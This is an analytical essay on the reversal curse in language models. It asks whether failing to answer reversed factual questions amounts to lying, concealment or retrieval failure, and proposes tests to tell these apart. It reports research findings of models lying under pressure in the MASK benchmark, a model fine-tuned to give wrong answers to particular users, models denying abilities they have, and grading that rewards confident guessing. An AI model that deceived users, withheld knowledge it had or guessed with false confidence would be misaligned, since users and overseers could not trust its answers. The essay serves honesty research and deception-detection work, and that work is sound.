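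A model that fails to recall a fact with thinking turned on may still be able to recall it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia and factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. By default, the models didn't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, although they need no such instruction for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers led models to recall more. The developers' usual training may have given the models little practice at searching their memory.

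Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote while thinking. When all the facts were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the harder set of questions and 71.1% on the easier one. When at least one fact was false, the figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. This is partly because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A model that tries to find a name by recalling facts about candidates can invent one of those facts, then give the wrong name with an apparent reason for it.

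## Whether a one-way failure is a contradiction, a lie or neither

Whether a reverse failure is dishonest depends partly on what the model says when it fails. A model that invents a fact to support a wrong name looks much more like a liar than one that says "I don't know".

### Four ways to fail

Suppose a model has correctly said that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. In a new conversation, someone asks it who Pfeiffer's son is. These invented replies show four ways it could fail:

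| Kind of failure | Reply | Does it contradict the forward answer? |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | "I don't know who her son is." | No |
| Wrong name | "Her son is John Smith." | Only if she has just one son |
| Denial | "She has no son." | Yes |
| False reason | "John Smith thanked her in his memoir, so he is her son." | Only if she has just one son |

Replying "I don't know" when asked who Pfeiffer's son is doesn't contradict the forward answer that she is Cruise's mother. The forward answer is about a family and the reply is about the speaker, so both can be true. Knowing that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother guarantees knowing that he is her son only for a reasoner who knows everything that follows from what it knows, and nobody does. A person can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

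A false name in the reverse direction contradicts the forward answer only if the question has a single right answer. Pfeiffer could have two sons, but "Abyssal Melodies" has one composer, so a model that names both Uriah Hawthorne and Xavier Pendleton has contradicted itself. An edited model also contradicts itself if it gives Paris as the capital of England in one direction and London in the other. Calderon and colleagues kept only questions with a single right answer, so any wrong name in their test conflicts with a correct forward answer.

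A denial contradicts the forward answer without any further assumption. A reply such as "There is no public information about her son" makes a false claim about the world, regardless of what the model has stored, but it sounds modest and is easy to confuse with a denial.

There seems to be no published count of how often each kind of failure occurs. When Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on celebrities' parents, they scored refusals and wrong names together. The nearest figure comes from Calderon and colleagues, who found that refusals and partly correct answers made up less than 5% of responses in their test. If the share was similar for reverse questions, most failures were wrong answers. But the grader gave wrong names and denials the same label, and the models were told to give only the answer, so they couldn't give reasons. The proportions could be quite different in ordinary conversation.

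### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper traces such guesses to both main stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to produce text like its training text, but it can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if it hasn't memorised them. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of Pfeiffer's son can be inferred from the training text, but a model that can't use the forward fact has no better basis for answering than it has for a stranger's birthday.

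They also describe errors that come from a poor model and not from missing information. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling the word out. Reverse failures that disappear with thinking look more like this second kind of error. (Kalai and colleagues don't analyse the reversal curse themselves, and mention it only in a list of causes that earlier work had proposed.)

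Later training could teach a model to decline, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, and declining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score of a guess is then

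p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model's best guess at Pfeiffer's son has a 5% chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, guessing is worth 0.05 points. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points and guessing has an expected score of −8.5.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they didn't test whether grading causes wrong answers to reverse questions. Older models did often guess, though. *BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models questions with no known answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, without inviting them to decline. The models refused between 22% and 50% of the time.

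### What a lie requires

A bluff on an exam isn't quite a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie, as philosophers usually do, as a statement that the speaker disbelieves but wants the hearer to believe. Its test therefore has to determine what a model believes before it can detect a lie.

Ren and colleagues test for lying by asking a model about the same proposition under different conditions. In one prompt, they pressure the model to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They also ask neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two questions about related details. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief differs from the truth. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet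 in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are no longer current, but the opposite correlations are a good reason to score honesty separately from accuracy.

The Pfeiffer case goes through the same steps as follows:

1. **Statement.** "John Smith" is a definite claim about her son. "I don't know" isn't, so it gives the test nothing to compare.
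2. **Belief.** If the neutral prompts ask only the reverse question and the model keeps saying "John Smith", that counts as its belief. If they also ask who Cruise's mother is, the answers clash, and the model counts as having no belief on the matter.
3. **Comparison.** A model that believes "John Smith" and says so is honest and wrong. A model with no belief can't state the opposite of what it believes.
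4. **Intent.** The user asked an ordinary question, and nothing in it gave the model a reason to mislead.

No version of the reply counts as a lie. The Pendleton answer is harder to classify, because the model reliably named Hawthorne when asked the plain question, so its statement differs from its apparent belief. But Ren and colleagues rely on their pressure prompts to supply the intent to mislead and don't check for it separately. A multiple-choice question contains no such pressure, so a mismatch there is at least as good evidence of unstable recall as of a lie.

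A model can pass this test and still be concealing what it knows. Ren and colleagues deliberately don't count omissions as lies, so a model that had Cruise's name available and said "I don't know" to protect his family's privacy would not count as lying.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define AI lies without mentioning belief, because they doubt that anyone can say what many systems believe. They call a false statement a lie if it was strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They suggest making this precise by imagining slightly different worlds, with other facts or other training. Across these worlds, a lie would change with whatever benefited the speaker, and hardly at all with the facts.

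A wrong name for Pfeiffer's son would often fail to track the facts, but it also has no evident connection to any benefit to the model. The closest thing to a benefit is the test score that Kalai and colleagues describe, which a model maximises by guessing the name most likely to be true. This kind of grading therefore favours accurate names, but it also favours unjustified confidence.

Evans and colleagues would still find fault with the answer, because they propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when a system could feasibly have recognised this. They judge negligence by the information the system had, what AI of the time could do with it, and the standards of the field in question, regardless of what caused the falsehood. By that rule, a wrong name becomes harder to excuse as models improve. GPT-5 recovered most of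 its missing reverse answers by thinking, so a similar model that guesses without thinking could be negligent even though it isn't lying.

### Whether the model believes the reverse statement

The second step of the MASK test gave two different results depending on which questions counted as related. This is a disagreement about what the model believes. If a belief is something that guides what a speaker says, the model arguably has no belief about Pfeiffer's son, because nothing seems to guide its reverse answer. After training on "A is B", the models of Berglund and colleagues gave the right name no more probability than a random one when tested in the reverse direction, and editing the forward fact usually leaves the reverse answer unchanged.

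Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give this view a philosophical basis. They propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: it fits together logically and survives rewording.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: it helps determine what the model outputs.

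Each comes in degrees. In one of their examples of coherence, which closely resembles the reversal curse, a model should have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", since both describe one state of affairs. They also cite Donald Davidson, who held that isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere with others aren't beliefs at all. On that view, the failure in reverse casts some doubt on whether the model believes even the forward statement.

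That goes too far for a single lapse. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, and a model that uses the forward fact across many questions meets their other conditions quite well. Their coherence condition also doesn't match the Pfeiffer question, because it concerns how a model marks a complete sentence as true or false. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" contains his name, so a model could judge it true by recalling his mother in the forward direction. It could therefore have coherent beliefs about the fact stated in either order and still be unable to produce his name. The yes-or-no questions about the Maradona brothers test coherence better, because both names are present in either order, and OLMo 2 accepted the fact in only one.

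The opposing view is that the model holds the fact but can't retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues argue for this from their results on encoding, multiple-choice questions and thinking, and compare this failure to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. We would normally say that a person in that state believes the fact, and so would the person.

This is convincing for "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which the model can produce, but less so for the reverse, because a model with only a forward link could pass all of those tests by checking candidate names. Whether to say the model "holds the fact" is partly a choice of words. It has a link from Cruise to Pfeiffer, and a person with that link would nearly always have the reverse link too, so we don't usually distinguish the two when we talk about belief.

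### Knowledge that a model never states

The strongest evidence that models can hold more knowledge than their answers show comes from examining their internals. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which predates *Thinking to Recall*, tested three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model had about 8 or 9 billion weights.

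For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model mark them as right or wrong. If the reference answer wasn't among them, they added it. They then measured knowledge by how well a given score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it assigned to the answer, or to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For another score, the researchers trained a linear probe on separate questions. The probe used the model's internal state after the question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer was right. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score, the researchers call this hidden knowledge.

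One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The two right and four wrong answers formed eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, its probability of saying "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

The probe did better in all twelve combinations of model and relation. K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among them.

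The reversal curse may account for some of this hidden knowledge. The probe reads the model's state only after a candidate is in the text, so the model could be recalling forward from each author to their books, as it could with multiple-choice options. The probability of saying "True" also requires the candidate to be in the prompt, and it beat the other output-based scores every time, which fits this explanation. But the probe beat that score too, so checking in the forward direction probably doesn't explain all of the hidden knowledge. Finding out would require sorting the questions by the order of the names in training, which Gekhman and colleagues didn't do.

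A probe can also pick up something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier probes that exceeded 80% accuracy on simple facts but fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing answers to the same question, but their test still shows only that a trained probe can extract the information, not that the model uses it. In the 9% of cases where the right answer never appeared, the model evidently didn't use the information when choosing what to write, so by the condition of use the information falls short of a belief.

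A model that fails to express something it knows isn't necessarily concealing it. It can conceal only what is available to it, and a thousand failed attempts are evidence that the knowledge isn't available, at least when the model answers in the ordinary way. It's also hard to see why anyone would have trained a model to hide which company makes a particular bus. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the differences between models come from their training data, methods and design.

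However, a model trained to withhold a name might produce the same pattern, with a probe finding the answer and the output omitting it. We should expect this gap between probe and output from both concealment and poor recall, so we can't use its size to tell them apart.

### Consistency as part of honesty

According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), the most widely accepted definitions of honesty center on self-knowledge and self-expression, where self-expression means faithfully expressing what the model knows. Under these definitions, a model that has stored a fact but doesn't state it when asked would fall short, whether it was hiding the fact or had failed to recall it.

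The best argument for such a standard is that a user sees only the answers. If a model names Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother and then says she has no son, the user can't rely on either reply without checking, and knowing about attention layers wouldn't help. Evans and colleagues similarly say that the harm of a falsehood doesn't depend on whether the system believed it.

*BeHonest* makes consistency one of three parts of honesty, alongside self-knowledge and not deceiving. Chern and colleagues say an honest model should not waver because of irrelevant conditions. They test consistency by varying the punctuation and spacing of a prompt, putting the right answer under the same letter in every worked example, asking the model whether it agrees with its own answer, and telling it it was wrong. GPT-4o kept its original choice 94.2% of the time when challenged, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3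 did so 33.6% of the time.

None of the four tests reverses a question, and their definition may not cover reversed questions. It requires consistent responses to prompts with similar meanings, but "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" have different answers. The definition would fit a pair of yes-or-no questions much better, such as whether A is married to B and whether B is married to A.

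Chern and colleagues also say that their scores don't identify dishonesty. They write that inconsistency could be a sign of dishonesty if a model consciously changes its answers, but could also come from the limits of the transformer design, and they don't separate the two. Their account of not deceiving applies only when the information is available to the model. Their self-knowledge test counts a question as known if the model can answer it correctly over several samples. A model that never names Pfeiffer's son would count as not knowing, so saying "I don't know" would raise its self-knowledge score.

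Another problem with a standard that ignores causes is that it makes honesty depend on skill. Pan and colleagues raised reverse scores by hiding words in the training text. Under the broad definition, this made their models more honest, although the models' tendency to withhold information had not changed. Consistency is worth measuring, and users have good reason to demand it, but calling every lapse dishonest would leave us with no separate term for models that withhold information.

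### What "I don't know" reports

The mildest reply in the table, "I don't know", could still be false, because it is a claim about the model. If Cruise's name is linked to Pfeiffer's somewhere in the weights, a critic could say that the model has misreported its own state.

If a model answers the reverse question with "I don't know", whether that reply is true depends on what knowing means. By the standard of Calderon and colleagues, a model that fails the reverse question doesn't know the fact, so the reply is true. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A model could have that ability and still be unable to answer, and its "I don't know" would then be false by their definition. In ordinary use, people who say "I don't know" are seldom making a claim about what is stored in their memory. Someone who says it because they can't remember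 an actor's name hasn't lied, even if the name comes back an hour later.

Kalai and colleagues offer a more practical standard that doesn't depend on what the model's weights contain. The model should decline to answer when its chance of being right is below a stated threshold, and testers can check this by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, "I don't know" is the right reply if the model would name Cruise in one attempt out of twenty, but it is misleading if the model would name him nearly every time.

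The model's chance of success can also depend on its settings, such as whether it thinks before answering. A model might be very unlikely to name Cruise immediately but very likely to name him after thinking. "I don't know" would then fairly describe what it can do immediately but understate what it could do with more effort.

Even a false "I don't know" would be a lie only if the model had some sign that it knew. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue has such a sign, because they feel that they know it. The probe in *Inside-Out* found its signal after the right answer was already in the text, and the study didn't test for one before that. A model given only Pfeiffer's name may have no sign that her son is someone it could describe at length. "I can't recall her son's name" would be a safer reply, because it is true of a model that has stored the fact but can't retrieve it.

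## How to tell a retrieval failure from concealment

If a model says it doesn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it may be unable to recall his name or it may be withholding it. A tester can't tell which from one reply, but the two explanations predict different patterns across many questions, and the tester can look for these by changing one thing at a time.

| What the tester checks or changes | Storage or retrieval gap | Concealment |
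|---|---|---|
| Order of the names in the training text | Failures follow the order | Failures follow the topic, whatever the order |
| Direction of the question | The model fails in one direction | It fails in both, since either answer reveals the link |
| Base model | It has the same gap | It has no gap, if later training taught the withholding |
| Probability of the right name, with no options listed | No higher than for a random name, if the model never learned the reverse | Higher, if the model only declines to say the name; lower, if training suppressed that name |
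| Thinking | The gap shrinks | Little changes, or the thinking contains a reason to withhold |
| Fact placed in the prompt | The failure vanishes | The model may still decline |
| Who asks, and what is at stake | No effect | The answer changes |

### How each test can mislead

In the celebrity data, it is hard to separate the effect of name order from the effect of privacy. Texts usually name the celebrity before the parent, and the parent is also the more private person, so a model that learned the link in only one direction would fail many of the same questions as a model that withholds private information. Facts about things other than people give a cleaner comparison. Nobody has a privacy reason to hide which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so if a model knows where the band first played but can't name the band when given the club, privacy doesn't explain the failure.

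Concealment can also be one-directional. Developers teach refusals by training on examples, and fine-tuning often changes an answer in only one direction. When Ma, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to name England as the country whose capital is Paris, its answer to the reverse question didn't change. The reversal curse might apply to refusals in the same way, so a model trained to decline "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" might still answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" A model can also fail in both directions without concealing anything. GPT-5 without thinking failed both ways on about 8% of the facts it had encoded.

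If a base model recalls a fact in one direction but not the other, privacy training isn't needed to produce that gap. Later training could still have added refusals, and researchers often can only get a base model from a different developer than the chat model they are studying.

Berglund and colleagues point out a limit of the probability test, which is that a model might have inferred "B is A" and still not output it. Their result makes this unlikely for the invented celebrities, because the model would have to suppress each name to about the probability of a random one, in every training run. But the test measures only the model's output, so it would miss a link that the model has stored but never uses.

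A model with no reverse link can still find the right name by thinking, because it can list candidates and check each one in the forward direction. Thinking can also change whether a model is willing to answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) regard a plain statement of deceptive intent in a model's thinking as generally unambiguous evidence of deception. They warn against taking the absence of such a statement as evidence that a model isn't deceiving, since thinking doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and future models may be able to deceive without writing out a plan.

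When the fact is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall it, but it also has much less reason to hide it because the user evidently knows it already. Even a model with a privacy rule might then repeat the name. A correct answer is therefore consistent with either retrieval failure or concealment, while continued refusal is strong evidence against retrieval failure.

Changing who asks the question can accidentally give the model a clue. A user who claims to be a film historian hints that the son works in film, which may be enough for the model to recall Tom Cruise. The descriptions of the askers should differ in how much the model might trust them and give no hint of the answer.

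### False alarms from mismatched answers

Suppose a detector asks about each fact in both directions and reports concealment whenever only one answer is right. GPT-5 without thinking scored 82.9% forwards and 74% in reverse, so if the model were honest, the detector would wrongly report concealment for at least 8.9% of the facts.

Let F be the share of encoded facts that the model gets right forwards, R the share it gets right in reverse, and B the share it gets right both ways. The share it gets right only forwards is F − B. Since B can't be larger than R,

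F − B ≥ F − R = 82.9% − 74% = 8.9%.

If GPT-5 is hiding nothing, the detector raises at least 89 false alarms per 1,000 encoded facts. When the model uses thinking, the gap narrows to about 2 percentage points, and the minimum falls to 20 false alarms per 1,000.

The number of false alarms equals the minimum only if the model gets every fact right forwards that it gets right in reverse. The percentages that Calderon and colleagues published imply that GPT-5 got about 18% of encoded facts right only forwards and 9% right only in reverse. Each fact it gets right only in reverse narrows the gap between its two scores but adds a mismatch, so the detector would raise roughly 270 false alarms per 1,000 facts, three times the minimum. With thinking, GPT-5 scores about 95% and 93%, so the number could be anywhere from 20 to 120.

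A detector that uses only one answer per question would also flag mismatches that arise by chance. The published scores count a question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are right, so a fact that a model gets right five times out of eight in each direction passes both ways. But with a single answer in each direction, one would be right and the other wrong about 47% of the time (2 × ⅝ × ⅜).

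False alarms matter most when concealment is rare. If a model hid 10 facts in every 1,000 and the detector caught them all, the minimum false alarm rate would still flag about 88 retrieval failures, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. With 270 false alarms, fewer than one in 25 would be correct. These figures assume the detector catches every hidden fact, but it would miss any fact the model hides in both directions, because that produces no mismatch.

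The same scores are more useful as a baseline. A tester could compare reverse failures on a sensitive topic with those on neutral facts that are equally well known and appear in the same order in the training text. A higher failure rate on the sensitive topic would be worth investigating. Failures in both directions need such a baseline too, because GPT-5 fails both ways on about 80 of every 1,000 facts it encodes, presumably for ordinary reasons.

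### Consistency checks and lie detectors

The idea of judging a model by whether its answers fit together predates the reversal curse. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to find mistakes in models whose answers nobody can check directly. They use rules of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where the x's are inputs and f(x) is the model's output. If the inputs are related in the way P describes, then the correct outputs must be related in the way Q describes. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should have given it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Breaking such a rule proves that at least one output is wrong but doesn't identify which.

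Their chess results show that an inconsistency reveals little about honesty. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Leela has nobody to deceive, and more computation makes its scores more consistent, much as thinking narrows GPT-5's gap.

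Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. The reversal curse is a counterexample, because a model can truthfully name Tom Cruise's mother and then give a wrong name for her son if it lacks the link from her name to his. A model that has learned to decline both questions would be consistent.

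We could write a forward and a reverse question as one of their rules. P would be the condition that the questions ask about the same pair from opposite ends, and Q the condition that the answers name that pair. The rule holds strictly only if each question has one right answer, which excludes "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Refusals are also a problem, because they make no claim about the pair that we could check against Q.

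Their rules don't control for the direction of a factual question, and didn't have to, because a chess engine is given the whole board and their other tests concern forecasts and legal judgements. The problem arises when someone applies the method to facts that a model has to recall. The later honesty tests by Ren and colleagues and by Chern and colleagues don't control for direction either.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, look for lies by asking the model unrelated questions afterwards, without access to its internals. These questions don't depend on the missing reverse link, so the reversal curse can't create a mismatch in the same way. It could still mislead the detector if the honest examples used to develop it are mostly correct answers. A sincere wrong name would then resemble neither the honest examples nor the lies, and the detector might classify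 it as a lie. Nobody seems to have tested a lie detector on models that fail a reverse question because their training text stated the fact in only one order.

One simple control is to reword a question without changing its direction and check whether the model's answers stay consistent. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to the source with conversational wording in 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without thinking. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant differences. These tests compare overall success rates, so a model's answers about individual facts could still change with the wording. But if a model's answers vary much more between rewordings on one topic than on others, the reversal curse doesn't explain the difference.

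### Why labelled cases of deception are hard to obtain

To test a deception detector, researchers need answers they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that no such examples exist yet for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. The label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, neither of which is easy to establish.

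Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its appearance, an opossum plays dead by instinct in response to a threat, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Smith and colleagues place this model with the opossum, because it probably isn't trying to influence what Alice believes. It would still pass the audience test in the table, because its answers depend on who asks. Under the working definition, a learned habit like this counts as concealment if the right answer is available to the model, whether or not the model has a plan.

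Refusals raise the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they consider a request carefully or react to some feature of its wording. They add that trained models sometimes deny abilities they plainly have in other contexts, and consider it an open question whether the models are aware of this.

In many datasets, including the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, a statement counts as a lie if it doesn't match what the model says in another setting. Smith and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such a mismatch shows a lie.

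The model may be playing a part. One of the benchmark's prompts makes the model a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has to tell the President whether its classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. In the benchmark's role-play scenarios, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop roleplaying nearly always worked. They infer that Gemini had in some sense come to believe it was Qwen, in which case saying so wasn't a lie. They thought it less likely that Gemini was simply following instructions, because asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

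A reversal failure adds a third way to get the label wrong. If the neutral question and the question under pressure ask about a fact in opposite directions, the answer may change because of the direction alone. The mismatch also doesn't show which answer reflects the model's belief. Smith and colleagues point out that actions can settle this for a person or an animal, but a model that only converses gives us only more statements. They suggest that models acting as software agents may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements.

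### When a refusal and a real gap coincide

Privacy training is the hardest case because it can suppress an answer the model couldn't have given anyway. For example, a model might have learned about a private person and their famous relative.

| Order in training | Not trained to withhold | Trained to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Gives the famous name | Declines, and conceals a name it could have given |
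| Famous name first only | Gives a wrong name or says it doesn't know | Declines, with no name to conceal |

Both models trained to withhold give the user the same refusal, but only the first is concealing anything. The second starts concealing if it works out the name while thinking, by checking candidates, and then declines to state it.

Berglund and colleagues raised the possibility that GPT-4 was withholding answers to protect people's privacy. A rule that protected private people should have blocked the forward question first, because its answer, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", is the private name. GPT-4 gave that name freely, and it named a parent for most of the celebrities in the test. The reverse answer would have revealed only the name of a film star. Berglund and colleagues also note that a simple web search finds these parents, so there was little to protect.

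But a refusal that the model learned as a reaction to wording could produce failures in the reverse direction only, just as a missing link would. Suppose training taught GPT-4 to decline questions about people who don't seem famous. It would still answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but decline "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

The way a model fails helps distinguish a retrieval failure from concealment. A privacy rule should produce refusals, while a missing link produces both refusals and wrong names, especially when the instructions discourage declining. Indirect questions may help more, such as which films Pfeiffer's son has appeared in or how old he is. A model without the reverse link should do no better on these than on his name, but a model that has learned only to withhold the name might describe his career.

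Researchers could build all four models in the table using invented people. They would fine-tune a model on some pairs in both orders and others in one, confirm which names it can produce, and then train a copy to decline, so that they know the cause of each refusal. Smith and colleagues' doubt about fine-tuned models applies here too, since such training shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes and may create a simple reflex. Once the copy has learned to decline, the researchers also can't confirm that it still has the name by asking for it. Smith and colleagues favor hidden beliefs that affect other behavior, such as a belief about a user's gender that the model won't state but acts on. For a hidden name, answers to the indirect questions could serve as that other behavior.

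### The Pfeiffer question, test by test

For GPT-4 as it was in 2023, the tests in the table give the following results.

1. **Order.** Nobody outside OpenAI can check the training text. Articles about Cruise are much more likely to introduce his mother after him than the other way round, which fits a retrieval gap.
2. **Direction.** GPT-4 named the mother and failed to name the son. A general rule against linking the two would have blocked both answers. A rule triggered by an unfamiliar name in the question remains possible.
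3. **Base model.** GPT-4's own base model wasn't available for the test. The Llama-1 models had the same difficulty with celebrities' parents as a group.
4. **Probability.** Berglund and colleagues ran this test on invented people, and didn't report it for GPT-4 and Pfeiffer. Comparing "Tom Cruise" with a random actor would mislead, because his name is common in any text about films. A better comparison is between the probability of "Tom Cruise" after Pfeiffer's name and after the names of unrelated women. Pairs used for this test shouldn't share a surname. One of the worked examples in the original prompts gives Jennifer Lawrence as a child of Karen Lawrence, where the surname alone narrows the answer.
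5. **Thinking.** GPT-4 answered without it. The newer models' gains on reverse questions make a retrieval gap more plausible in general, but they are different models.
6. **Fact in the prompt.** GPT-4 could reverse a fact it had just read. If it had refused to do so for Pfeiffer in particular, that would have pointed to a rule about her or about people like her.
7. **Asker.** There is no published comparison for this question. A tester would put it in identical words for several users whose descriptions don't hint at films, and look for differences larger than those between repeated attempts by the same user.

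The results so far favor a retrieval gap, but the evidence comes mostly from other models and other facts, and it doesn't rule out a privacy refusal in this conversation. The fourth, sixth and seventh tests would best distinguish the two, but they require the original model. For a current model, the tester should also choose a family that isn't a well-known example of the reversal curse.
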